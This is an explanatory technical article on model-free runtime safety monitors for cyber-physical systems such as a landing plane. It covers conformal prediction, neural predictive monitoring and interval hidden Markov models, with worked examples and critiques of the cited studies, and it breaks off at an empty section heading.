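# Model-free runtime monitors based on conformal prediction and regression, and their accuracy on stochastic systems

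## Runtime monitors, random dynamics and conformal prediction

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and warns of a current or upcoming safety violation. Engineers attach monitors to machines in which software controls physical parts, such as aircraft, cars, robots and medical devices. A traditional monitor reports a violation when it occurs, while a predictive monitor warns early enough to switch to a backup controller or abort the manoeuvre. Some recent predictive monitors combine a predictor learned from example runs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to attach a guaranteed error rate to the predictor's output.

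In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on stochastic systems. It performed poorly, and they attributed this to its being designed on the assumption that the current state determines the future. Whether they are right depends on what the monitor predicts and what its guarantee covers.

### The landing plane

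*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses the example of an autonomous plane descending toward a runway that a nearby maintenance vehicle may cross. The plane can't observe the vehicle's position directly. It relies on a perception module that is sometimes wrong, though errors become much rarer as the plane gets close. The model has three distance zones for the plane and three positions for the vehicle, R, M and L. Suppose the reports so far are R, R, M. If the vehicle really is at M while the plane is in the nearest zone, the situation is very dangerous and the plane should go around, but the last report may be wrong.

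The monitor uses that string of reports, its observations, to decide whether to raise an alarm. Its horizon is the number of future steps over which it predicts. In the smallest airport model that Skurka and colleagues use, the monitor receives 15 observations and predicts over the next 25 steps. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold chosen by the designer.

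A monitor can miss an unsafe case or raise an alarm in a safe one. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 approaches would end in a violation if the plane carried on. The monitor raises an alarm in 45 of those 50, and also in 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Its false negative rate, the share of unsafe cases without an alarm, is 5 in 50, or 10 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of safe cases with an alarm, is 190 in 950, or 20 per cent. A higher threshold means fewer alarms, so the false positive rate falls and the false negative rate rises. At a threshold of 1, the monitor never raises an alarm, so it misses every unsafe approach. A single pair of rates therefore gives little information about a monitor, and Skurka and colleagues plot both rates over the whole range of thresholds.

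### With and without a model

The monitor can calculate its output from a model of how the plane and the vehicle move and how the perception module errs. This is often a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states change at random and each state produces observations at random. A model-free monitor uses no such model when it runs. It is a function learned from data, such as a neural network that takes the last fifteen reports and returns a number.

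The term "model-free" is a little misleading, because it describes how the monitor runs, not how it was built. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, trained a model-free monitor on examples labelled by simulation, and a simulator is a model. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, point out that the trajectories can also come from the real system, and that nobody has to know the system's equations.

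Model-free monitors do without a system model at runtime, even when one exists, mostly for speed. The tutorial *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) explains that an exact check of all the system's possible behaviour generally takes too much computation to run on board, whereas one pass through a neural network takes little. In other cases, there was never an accurate model. However, model-free methods typically need a great many examples, according to Skurka and colleagues.

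### Three kinds of dynamics, and noisy sensors

A system's dynamics are the rule by which its state changes. The 2023 tutorial sorts systems into three cases by what the present state implies about the future, and the vehicle by the runway can illustrate all three.

- **Deterministic:** the vehicle's position, speed and program now fix every later position. There is exactly one future.
- **Nondeterministic:** the driver may cross or wait, and the model attaches no probabilities to the choice. A cautious analysis has to assume the worst one.
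- **Stochastic:** the driver crosses with some probability at each step. The present state fixes a probability distribution over futures and nothing more.

What it means for a state to be safe depends on the type of system. In a deterministic system, a state is either safe or unsafe, and one simulated run is enough to determine which. In a nondeterministic system, a state is safe only if every possible run from it is safe. In a stochastic system, the same state can lead to both safe and unsafe runs, so its safety is expressed as a probability.

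Real models can combine probabilistic and nondeterministic behavior. Junges and colleagues treat the sensor's errors as probabilistic and the vehicle's movements as nondeterministic, since precise data on how such vehicles behave may be lacking. Their monitor computes the risk under every way of resolving the driver's choices and reports the highest. Combining the two kinds of behavior requires more computation. A monitor that tracks possible states needs only a set of states in a purely nondeterministic system and only one distribution in a purely probabilistic one. With both, it must track sets of distributions, whose number can grow exponentially.

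Randomness in the system is a different thing from noise in its sensors, and the difference matters a good deal for what follows. Stripped down, the system in the 2021 paper by Cairoli and colleagues looks like this:

$$s_{i+1} = F(s_i), \qquad y_i = \mu(s_i) + w_i .$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $y_i$ is the observation, and $w_i$ is random measurement noise. Only the right-hand equation is random. Noisy and partial readings make the monitor's task hard, but the only uncertainty is about the current state. If enough observations determine that state, they also determine the future. In a stochastic system, the left-hand equation also has a random term $v_i$, giving $s_{i+1} = F(s_i, v_i)$, so even perfect sensors can't determine the outcome. Skurka and colleagues separate these two sources of randomness in their definition of a system, with one probability distribution over the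 paths the system can take and another over the observations that a given path can produce.

### Risk

In this setting risk is the probability that the system violates its safety requirement within the horizon, given what is known now. (Elsewhere the word often means probability multiplied by the size of the harm.) If the whole path $\pi$ up to the present were known, the risk over a horizon of $h$ steps would be

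$$r^h(\pi) = \Pr(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps} \mid \pi).$$

A monitor has only the observations $\tau$ to go on, so it must average over the paths that could have produced them:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{\pi} \Pr(\pi \mid \tau)\, r^h(\pi).$$

Suppose that after the reports R, R, M, the vehicle has a 60 per cent chance of being at M, where the risk is 0.5, and a 40 per cent chance of still being at R, where the risk is 0.05. The average risk is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. The plane goes around if the threshold is 0.2 and lands if it is 0.4.

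Among all functions of the observations, this average has the smallest mean squared error, so Skurka and colleagues call the monitor that outputs it the ideal monitor. Even this monitor makes errors that no amount of training data can remove. Of all the approaches that look like this one, 68 per cent would end without a violation, and at a threshold of 0.2 each of those counts as a false alarm.

For a deterministic system, each $r^h(\pi)$ is either 0 or 1, so the risk is the probability that the system is already in a state that leads to a violation.

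### Robustness

Robustness is a signed number that measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a requirement. A yes-or-no verdict does not include this margin, so a plane that clears the vehicle by 50 metres and one that clears it by 50 centimetres both count as safe.

The requirement itself needs a precise form, and most of the work on these monitors writes it in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced the logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, gave its formulas numerical values. Take the requirement "always stay at least 5 metres away", and a trajectory of five steps:

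| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle (m) | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Distance minus 5 m | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

"Always" takes the minimum over time, so the robustness is 1.5 metres, which means the trajectory satisfies the requirement with at least 1.5 metres to spare at every step. If the distance at step 3 had been 4 metres, the robustness would have been −1 metre. "Eventually", as in "reach the gate at some point", takes the maximum instead. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the standard reading of the sign, in which a positive value means the requirement is satisfied, a negative value means it is violated, and zero is inconclusive.

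The robustness is easy to compute once the run is over, but during the run it is only partly known. After step 2 of the table, the smallest margin so far is 2 metres, so we know only that the final robustness cannot be higher than 2. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) shows how to evaluate such partial trajectories, for which the data may not yet decide the verdict. A predictive monitor also estimates the missing part.

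The quantity to estimate again depends on the dynamics. In a deterministic system, each state has one robustness value. In a nondeterministic system, the relevant value is the lowest robustness over all possible runs from the state. In a stochastic system, robustness is random and varies between runs from the same state. If four of twenty simulated runs from a state have negative robustness, the estimated risk at that state is 0.2.

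### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a predictor $f$ takes the observations $x$, estimates the robustness $y$ of the rest of the approach, and returns 2.6 metres. Whether that is safe depends on how wrong the predictor tends to be. Its errors on its training data are a poor guide, because it was fitted to those data, so conformal prediction measures its errors on fresh examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For regression, where the target is a number, it works as follows.

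1. Divide the labelled examples in two and train the predictor $f$ on one part.
2. The other part, with $n$ examples, is the calibration set. For each of its examples compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the true value fits the prediction. The usual choice is the absolute error, $s_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding up. This is the threshold $\hat q$.
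4. For a new input $x$, output the interval from $f(x) - \hat q$ to $f(x) + \hat q$.

Here are nineteen invented calibration scores in metres, sorted: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4, 3.1. For 90 per cent coverage the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so $\hat q$ = 2.4 and the interval around the prediction of 2.6 runs from 0.2 to 5.0 metres. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the interval reaches below zero raises no alarm here. For 95 per cent coverage the position is 19, so $\hat q$ = 3.1 and the interval runs from −0.5 to 5.7 metres, and the same monitor raises an alarm on the same approach.

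If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the twenty positions among the nineteen calibration scores. It is therefore no larger than the eighteenth smallest with probability 18/20, or 90 per cent. The same reasoning explains the $n+1$, which corrects for the small sample. With ten calibration scores, the plain 90 per cent quantile is the ninth smallest, and a new score lands at or below it with probability 9/11, or only 82 per cent. The corrected position is the tenth, which gives 10/11, or 91 per cent.

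Nineteen is also the smallest number of scores that gives a usable interval at 95 per cent. With eighteen, the threshold would have to be the nineteenth smallest score, which does not exist, so it is taken to be infinite and the interval contains every number. Lindemann and colleagues show that a finite threshold needs at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ scores, which is 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent.

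When the score is the absolute error, the interval has the same width for every input. Here it is 4.8 metres wide at the 90 per cent level, whether the vehicle is parked or rolling towards the runway. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this far from ideal when the amount of noise varies with the input. They regard the choice of score as the most important decision in the procedure.

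### From intervals to labels

Many monitors predict a label, safe or unsafe, and for these monitors conformal prediction outputs a set of labels. The procedure is the same except for the score. A classifier estimates a probability for each label, and the score of a calibration example is one minus the estimated probability of its true label, so a confident mistake scores close to 1. Once the quantile $\hat q$ is computed, the prediction set for a new input contains every label whose estimated probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

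If $\hat q$ is 0.7, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An approach that the classifier rates 0.9 safe and 0.1 unsafe yields the set {safe}. One that it rates 0.6 safe and 0.4 unsafe yields {safe, unsafe}, which doesn't settle whether the approach is safe. With a lower threshold, say $\hat q$ = 0.35, the second approach yields the empty set, because neither label reaches 0.65. In the 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues, a prediction counts as reliable only if its set contains exactly one label.

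An equivalent calculation goes through p-values. Assume for the moment that a candidate label is the true one, compute its score $s$, and count how many of the $n$ calibration scores are at least as large:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means the candidate label fits unusually badly. The prediction set keeps the labels whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$. For example, if sixteen of nineteen calibration scores are at least as large as the score for "safe" and one is at least as large as the score for "unsafe", the p-values are 17/20 = 0.85 and 2/20 = 0.10. At $\alpha$ = 0.10 only "safe" remains, while at $\alpha$ = 0.05 both labels remain. Cairoli and colleagues also derive confidence and credibility from the p-values, two measures of how far to trust a single prediction.

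### What the guarantee covers

For intervals and for sets the theorem is the same. If $C(x)$ is the output for input $x$, then

$$\Pr\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

The coverage guarantee holds for any predictor, good or bad, and for a calibration set of any size $n$. When ties between scores have probability zero, the coverage is also at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$, so it exceeds $1 - \alpha$ only slightly when $n$ is large.

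The probability in the theorem is an average, which is why statisticians call the property marginal coverage. The average is taken partly over calibration sets, so a monitor that keeps a single calibration set has coverage somewhat above or below the target. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90 per cent, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent. With nineteen examples, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so a monitor could easily cover only 83 per cent of cases for as long as it is in service.

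The theorem's coverage guarantee is also averaged over inputs. It does not ensure the same coverage at each particular input, known as conditional coverage, and it does not bound the false negative rate. If 5 approaches in 100 are unsafe, a monitor that always outputs {safe} has 95 per cent coverage but misses every violation. A variant called label-conditional conformal prediction addresses the false negatives by guaranteeing the error rate separately for each label.

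Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration examples and the new example are equally likely to appear in every order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, but successive moments of one flight do not, because each resembles the one before. Cairoli and colleagues (2021) tested both independently drawn starting states and windows sliding along a trajectory. The sliding windows break the assumption, yet the measured coverage still agreed with the nominal level. This is reassuring for their six systems, but it does not prove that coverage will hold in general. Using the monitor can also break exchangeability. Lindemann and colleagues describe how a controller that acts on a conformal bound changes the distribution of the errors from which the bound was calculated.

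The theorem does not require deterministic dynamics. It covers pairs $(x, y)$ from any distribution, including one in which the same $x$ can occur with different values of $y$. An engineer can run a stochastic simulator once from each of many independently drawn states, record whether each run ended in a violation, and calibrate on the results, and the coverage guarantee still holds. However, the guarantee applies to the outcome of the single run that follows, not to the probability of a violation from that state. It also does not limit the size of the prediction set. The set {safe, unsafe} always contains the true label, so a monitor that returned it on every approach would have perfect coverage but give the pilot no information.

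## Neural predictive monitoring: a conformal monitor built for deterministic systems

The conformal monitor that Skurka and colleagues ran on stochastic benchmarks belongs to a line of work called neural predictive monitoring. A slow, exact tool first labels many thousands of example states according to whether a violation lies ahead. A neural network trained on these labels can then reproduce them almost instantly. The network still makes mistakes, and conformal prediction helps identify which of its predictions are doubtful.

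### The 2019 monitor

*Neural Predictive Monitoring* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to hybrid systems, whose state combines continuous quantities with a discrete mode. In a water tank, for example, the level is continuous and the pump is either on or off. The researchers labelled each sampled state by using a simulator or a model checker (a program that examines every possible run) to determine whether the system could reach an unsafe state from there within the time bound. Three of their five systems were deterministic, and the other two, a cruise controller and a set of three water tanks, were nondeterministic. Every state has exactly one correct label in both kinds of system, but labelling took longer for the nondeterministic ones because a solver had to consider all the runs.

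The network was small, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and it labelled 99.58 per cent of test states correctly on average. Over five test sets of 10,000 states each, it made about 208 errors. A rejection rule, explained below, flagged all but two of them. It also flagged many correct predictions, rejecting between 3.5 and 9.9 per cent of all predictions, depending on the system. Retraining with additional doubtful states reduced the errors to about 49. Adding the same number of randomly chosen states reduced them only to about 161, so most of the gain came from how the states were chosen.

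A journal version, *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (2021), compared the conformal method with a Bayesian one on six hybrid systems. The conformal method performed consistently better, and the Bayesian one needed careful tuning for each problem.

All of this assumes that the monitor knows the exact state of the system, which a real monitor rarely does.

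### Where determinism enters

The 2021 monitor works from sensor readings instead. Cairoli and colleagues describe the system with four equations:

$$v_{i+1} = F_{q_i}(v_i, a_i, t_i), \qquad q_{i+1} = J_{q_i}(v_i), \qquad a_i = C_{q_i}(v_i), \qquad y_i = \mu(v_i, q_i) + w_i .$$

Here $v_i$ stands for the continuous quantities at step $i$, $q_i$ for the mode, $a_i$ for the control action and $t_i$ for the time. The state $s_i$ consists of $v_i$ and $q_i$. The first two equations give the continuous quantities and the mode at the next step, and the third is the controller. As in the simplified version given earlier, only the last equation, which turns the state into a sensor reading, contains noise.

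To make a training example, the researchers draw a random starting state and simulate a window of 32 states. They pass each state through $\mu$ and add fresh noise, which gives 32 readings. Then they simulate from the last state in the window to the horizon. The label is 1 if the run enters the unsafe set and 0 otherwise.

Because the dynamics are deterministic, this single run gives the true answer for that state, not an estimate. Cairoli and colleagues explain in their 2023 tutorial that this is why they can label states by simulation, without a model checker.

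If the monitor knew the current state, it could in principle run the same simulation on board, and there would be less need for a neural network. But it has only the readings. The task is to find a function $g$ from windows of readings to labels that minimises

$$\Pr\big(g(\mathbf{y}_t) \neq \mathbf{1}(\text{the run from } s_t \text{ becomes unsafe within the horizon})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the window of noisy readings up to time $t$ and $s_t$ is the hidden state at that time.

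The monitor needs a window of readings because a single one seldom identifies the state. In one test system, a pair of coupled oscillators, the sensors measure positions but the safety requirement concerns velocity. Because the dynamics relate position to velocity, a series of positions reveals the velocity, apart from the noise, but a single position doesn't. In another, a model of enzyme activity, the sensors measure six of the seven variables and the requirement concerns the seventh.

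### One network or two

Cairoli and colleagues built the monitor in two ways. The end-to-end version is a single convolutional network, which runs small pattern detectors along a sequence. It takes the readings and returns a likelihood for each label. It does not use the true states in the training data.

The two-step version uses two networks. The state estimator learns to reconstruct the sequence of states from the readings, with mean squared error as its loss, and the state classifier learns to label sequences of exact states. Chained together, they turn readings into a label, but the classifier then receives reconstructed states, with errors that were absent from its training data. The researchers therefore train both networks together for another 100 passes through the data, minimising the sum of their losses. This fine-tuning adapts the classifier to the estimator's errors and can also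 make the estimator more accurate in the regions that matter most for safety. Training takes about 40 minutes in all, compared with 15 for the single network.

The state estimator had a lower average error on all six test systems than two standard methods that work from the system's equations, the unscented Kalman filter and moving horizon estimation. On the spiking neuron model, its error was about 1 per cent of the range of state values, compared with 55 per cent for the Kalman filter. An error that large suggests that the filter failed there, so the other systems probably give a fairer comparison. On the enzyme model, the errors were 0.8 per cent for the estimator and 3.5 per cent for the filter, and on the helicopter model they were 5.6 and 8.3 per cent.

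### Confidence and credibility

The conformal step produces a set of labels in the way described earlier for classifiers. The two p-values behind that set carry more information than the set itself, and the monitor summarises them in two numbers. Credibility is the larger p-value, which belongs to the predicted label. Confidence is one minus the smaller p-value. Some invented cases show how they differ:

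| p-value of "safe" | p-value of "unsafe" | Confidence | Credibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.85 | "Safe" fits well and "unsafe" does not |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Both labels fit |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | Neither label fits |

The prediction set contains exactly one label when $\alpha$ is at least the smaller p-value and less than the larger one. In the first row, this holds for $\alpha$ from 0.02 up to 0.85, which is most of the possible range. In the third row, it holds only from 0.01 up to 0.03.

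Bortolussi and colleagues informally describe confidence as the probability that the prediction is correct, which is too strong. In the third row, confidence is 0.99 for a prediction that deserves very little trust. A p-value only ranks one score among the calibration scores. It doesn't measure how often a violation follows readings like these, so neither number is an estimate of risk.

### The rejection rule

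The researchers learn from data how much confidence and credibility to require of a prediction. For each calibration example, they compute both values from the other calibration scores and note whether the network labelled the example correctly. They then train a linear support vector classifier on these pairs of confidence and credibility values. The classifier looks for a straight line that separates the errors from the correct predictions. At runtime, the rule rejects any prediction that falls on the errors' side of the line.

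Errors are rare, so a rule that never rejected anything would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The 2019 paper therefore penalizes missed errors more heavily in training, in proportion to how rare errors are. A designer who worries most about missed violations can raise the penalty for false negatives further.

Bortolussi and colleagues present their rule as optimal and sketch a proof. The sketch is not convincing, because a support vector classifier minimises a penalty based on distance from the line rather than the probability of a wrong rejection. The conformal guarantee doesn't support the claim either, since it covers the label sets and not the decision to trust a prediction. The case for the rule therefore rests on its performance in tests.

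The rule also takes up most of the computing time. In the 2021 experiments, a prediction took less than a microsecond, but computing its confidence and credibility took between 0.3 and 2 milliseconds because it required searching the calibration scores.

### Results on six simulated systems

Cairoli and colleagues tested both versions on an inverted pendulum, a spiking neuron, the coupled oscillators, the enzyme model, three connected water tanks, and a 28-variable helicopter model in which the sensors report only the altitude. For each system they generated 50,000 independent windows for training, 8,500 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. These are the two-step monitor's results on four of the systems, in per cent, with a coverage target of 95:

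| System | Accuracy | Errors detected | Predictions rejected | Coverage | Single-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 98.42 | 91.14 | 10.01 | 94.85 | 94.92 |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.68 | 100.00 | 3.51 | 95.63 | 95.63 |
| Water tanks | 98.93 | 96.26 | 10.46 | 96.60 | 96.97 |
| Helicopter | 99.84 | 100.00 | 4.03 | 94.97 | 94.97 |

On the enzyme model, accuracy was 99.24 per cent and the rule caught all 76 errors. The end-to-end version was usually a little less accurate than the two-step version and rejected about 11 per cent of predictions on average, compared with 9 per cent. The gap was widest on the pendulum, where the only reading is one noisy number related to its energy. The end-to-end version was 96.27 per cent accurate there and rejected 27 per cent of its predictions.

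These are strong results for 2021, but catching the errors meant discarding many correct predictions. On the helicopter, the rule caught all 16 errors by rejecting 403 predictions, 387 of which were correct. On the pendulum, it failed to reject 10 of the 91 false negatives, which are unsafe cases that the monitor classified as safe. The tables count false negatives but omit the number of unsafe cases in each test set, so readers cannot calculate the false negative rate from them. If only 2 per cent of the cases were unsafe, a monitor with 99 per cent accuracy could still miss half of them.

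On the helicopter, nearly all the cases without a single-label set have an empty set rather than the ambiguous set {safe, unsafe}. Coverage equals the share of single-label sets there, so there were as many two-label sets as wrong single-label sets. There were at most 16 of each, because the classifier made only 16 errors. At least 487 of the 10,000 test cases therefore had empty sets, and the classifier was right about nearly all of them.

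The empty sets result from the coverage target. When a classifier is right 99.84 per cent of the time and the target is 95 per cent, the threshold becomes so strict that about 5 per cent of the true labels fail to meet it. A coverage failure on such a system is therefore usually an empty set attached to a correct prediction, and hardly ever a missed violation. A higher target, such as 99.5 per cent, would have removed most of the empty sets.

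The high accuracy also reflects the systems themselves. If $R$ is the ideal monitor's risk after a given window, even the best label is wrong with probability $\min(R, 1-R)$, and no classifier can do better on average. The two-step monitor was wrong in at most 1.6 per cent of cases on the systems in the table, so $\min(R, 1-R)$ must average about 0.016 or less, which means the outcome was nearly certain after almost every window. The landing plane's risk after the reports R, R, M, by contrast, was 0.32, so even the best label would be wrong in about a third of such approaches.

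### Active learning and the lost guarantee

Active learning means choosing new training examples where the current model is weakest. Cairoli and colleagues draw another 50,000 windows, keep those that the rejection rule flags, and label them by simulation. They split the new examples between the training and calibration sets in the original proportion and retrain. One round cut the average rejection rate from 11 to 8 per cent for the end-to-end version and from 9 to 6 per cent for the two-step version, with little change in accuracy.

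Active learning voids the formal guarantee, which requires calibration and test examples to be exchangeable. The calibration set now contains a higher proportion of hard cases than the monitor will meet in operation, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that active learning breaks exchangeability. Bortolussi and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the method stays sound as long as the new training and calibration examples come from the same distribution, but this does not ensure that the calibration examples match the test examples. A designer could restore the guarantee by calibrating the retrained network on a fresh sample drawn the same way as the test cases.

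Measured coverage still rose, from around 95 per cent to between 96.6 and nearly 100, and the share of single-label sets also rose on most systems. A looser threshold is a likelier explanation than the researchers' conclusion that the monitor had become more accurate, not more cautious. Their figures don't really support that conclusion. On the helicopter, the two-step monitor's accuracy fell from 99.84 to 99.79 per cent, while coverage and the share of single-label sets both rose from 94.97 to 97.69. Hard calibration examples have high scores, which raise the threshold, and a higher threshold turns many of the empty sets into correct single-label sets.

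### Sliding windows

In the experiments so far, every window came from its own randomly drawn starting state, whereas a monitor in operation receives successive windows from a single run. To imitate this, Cairoli and colleagues simulated long trajectories and cut each into 100 overlapping windows of 32 readings. They used 5,000 trajectories for training, 850 for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

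These windows are not exchangeable. Neighbouring windows share readings, and a trajectory that drifts towards danger contributes a cluster of difficult windows, so shuffling the windows would produce an obviously different sequence. The 85,000 calibration windows also carry much less information than 85,000 independent ones would.

With the same 95 per cent target, coverage ranged from 93.4 to 95.9 per cent across the six systems and both versions. The water tanks had the lowest figures, 93.4 and 93.6 per cent. Even those shortfalls could be due to chance if each trajectory counts as roughly one example instead of a hundred.

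Coverage held up because the calibration and test trajectories came from the same procedure, with independently drawn starting states, so a window picked at random from either group has the same distribution. Windows within a trajectory are dependent, but averaging over hundreds of trajectories mostly removes the effect of that dependence. The experiment doesn't show that coverage holds along any one trajectory, where failures may well occur in a row. It also doesn't test a monitor calibrated in one set of conditions and used in another.

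Accuracy fell more. On the pendulum, the two-step monitor dropped from 98.42 to 91.47 per cent and now rejected 31 per cent of its predictions. On the spiking neuron, its accuracy was 90.37 per cent and the rule missed 18 per cent of the errors, even though coverage was 95.01 per cent, almost exactly on target. The two-step design also lost its advantage, as the end-to-end version was more accurate on four of the six systems. The researchers suggest that a recurrent network might handle such data better, or that strongly correlated windows leave too much of the state space unexplored.

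The researchers also raised the variance of the sensor noise on the water tanks from 0.01 to 0.25 after training. Accuracy and error detection dropped, and the rejection rate rose. They propose using a rising rejection rate as a warning that conditions have changed, though they call the result preliminary.

### Random dynamics

In all of these experiments, only the sensors were random. The 2021 paper leaves fully stochastic systems to future work, and the 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues still covers partly observed systems only if they are deterministic. For systems with random dynamics and a known state, the same three researchers, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, designed a different monitor, which predicts quantiles of the robustness instead of a label. In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022), they present it as a remedy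 for the limitations of neural predictive monitoring, which they write handles only yes-or-no requirements about reaching unsafe states and "cannot adequately deal with stochastic dynamics".

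## The 2026 comparison on stochastic benchmarks

Skurka and colleagues wanted to show the benefit of first learning a model of the system and then calculating the risk from it. They included the 2021 conformal monitor and a regression monitor as model-free baselines. All their benchmarks have random dynamics, so the comparison tested the conformal monitor outside the conditions it was built for.

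### The ideal monitor and cautious monitors

A trace is the string of observations from one run. The ideal monitor minimises the mean squared error, which for a monitor $M$ is

$$L(M) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau) \sum_{\pi} \Pr(\pi \mid \tau)\,\big(M(\tau) - r^h(\pi)\big)^2 .$$

For a single trace $\tau$, the inner sum splits into two terms:

$$\big(M(\tau) - R(\tau)\big)^2 + \sum_{\pi} \Pr(\pi \mid \tau)\,\big(r^h(\pi) - R(\tau)\big)^2 .$$

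A monitor can reduce the first term to zero by returning $R(\tau)$, the average risk defined earlier, but it cannot change the second term, which measures how much the risk varies among paths that produce the same sensor reports. After the landing plane's reports R, R, M, the second term is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.32)² + 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.32)², or about 0.049.

Squared error penalises underestimates and overestimates equally, but on a plane the two mistakes have very different consequences. Skurka and colleagues therefore also define cautious monitors, which return at least the ideal value on every trace. For the reports R, R, M, an output of 0.35 is cautious and an output of 0.30 is not. A monitor that always returned 1 would also be cautious but of little use, so the goal is a cautious monitor that stays as close as possible to the ideal one, measured by the average absolute difference over traces.

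### Calculating risk from a model

When the hidden Markov model is known, the ideal monitor is easy to build. The usual method, forward filtering, keeps a probability for every hidden state. After each observation, it moves these probabilities forward one step using the model's transition probabilities, multiplies each by the chance that its state would produce that observation, and rescales them to sum to 1. At the end of the trace, it averages the states' risks, weighted by these probabilities.

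Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, give the example of a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor reports "dry" on a dry road and "icy" both on ice and off the road. Three paths, with a total probability of 22/40, could explain the reports dry, icy, icy. The car is still on the ice in only one of them, which has a probability of 9/40. Given these reports, the car is therefore off the road with probability 13/22, or about 0.59.

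A model-based monitor need not do this calculation while the system runs. Van der Maas and Junges convert a known model into a small automaton that reads the observations and raises an alarm in certain states. For the car, with a threshold of 0.25 and traces of up to three reports, an automaton that raises an alarm after two "icy" reports in a row is correct, meaning that it does so for every trace whose risk is above the threshold and for no trace whose risk is below it. Checking correctness is hard in general (coNP-complete), but their prototype found monitors that are provably correct on 10²² traces. Because correctness is defined by risk, a correct monitor can still miss bad outcomes. If the car is off the road with probability 0.2, the monitor raises no alarm, even though one in five such cars is off the road.

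Engineers rarely have an exact model, so several groups have tried to learn one. Babaee developed Prevent, a framework that learns a prediction model from independently sampled runs, calculates the probability of a violation in advance, and stores the results in a lookup table. Skurka and colleagues object that Prevent considers only the most likely hidden state at runtime. For the landing plane, it would assume that the plane is at M and return 0.5 when the risk is 0.32. If the probabilities were reversed, with a 40 per cent chance of M and a 60 per cent chance of R, it would return 0.05 when the risk is 0.23.

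### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Skurka and colleagues learn an interval hidden Markov model, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability. It represents the set of ordinary hidden Markov models that fit within those bounds. The monitor returns the highest risk that any model in the set assigns to the trace. If the true model is in the set, the monitor can't underestimate the true risk.

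The learner does not discover the structure of the model. The researchers supply the states and the list of possible transitions, drawing on domain knowledge such as Newtonian physics, and the learner estimates only the probabilities. Every interval starts as $[\epsilon, 1-\epsilon]$, with a small $\epsilon$, which assumes almost nothing. Suppose a new batch of runs visits a state $N$ times and takes a particular transition from it $k$ times. The learner then updates each bound $I$ of that transition's interval by

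$$I \leftarrow \frac{n I + k}{n + N}.$$

The number $n$ is the strength of the earlier estimate, measured in samples. The learner keeps two strengths. It uses the larger if the new frequencies agree with the old intervals and the smaller if they don't, so that contradictory data count for more. Both strengths then grow by $N$.

For instance, if an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 has a larger strength of 20 and the system takes the transition on 24 of 80 visits, the new lower bound is (20 × 0.1 + 24)/100 = 0.26 and the new upper bound is (20 × 0.9 + 24)/100 = 0.42. The width shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16.

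With unlimited data, the intervals converge to the true probabilities if the states are the right ones. The proof that the monitor is cautious requires the true probability to lie inside the interval, but with limited data the update rule doesn't ensure this. With the same starting values, 2,400 transitions in 8,000 visits would give an interval from 0.2995 to 0.3015. The standard error of a frequency from 8,000 visits is about 0.005, so the true probability would usually lie outside. This happens because the interval narrows in proportion to $1/N$, while sampling error falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Choosing the worst value in every interval at once still pushes the estimate upwards, which may make up for intervals that slightly miss the true probability. But only experiments can show whether such a monitor is cautious after a finite number of runs.

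### Finding the highest risk

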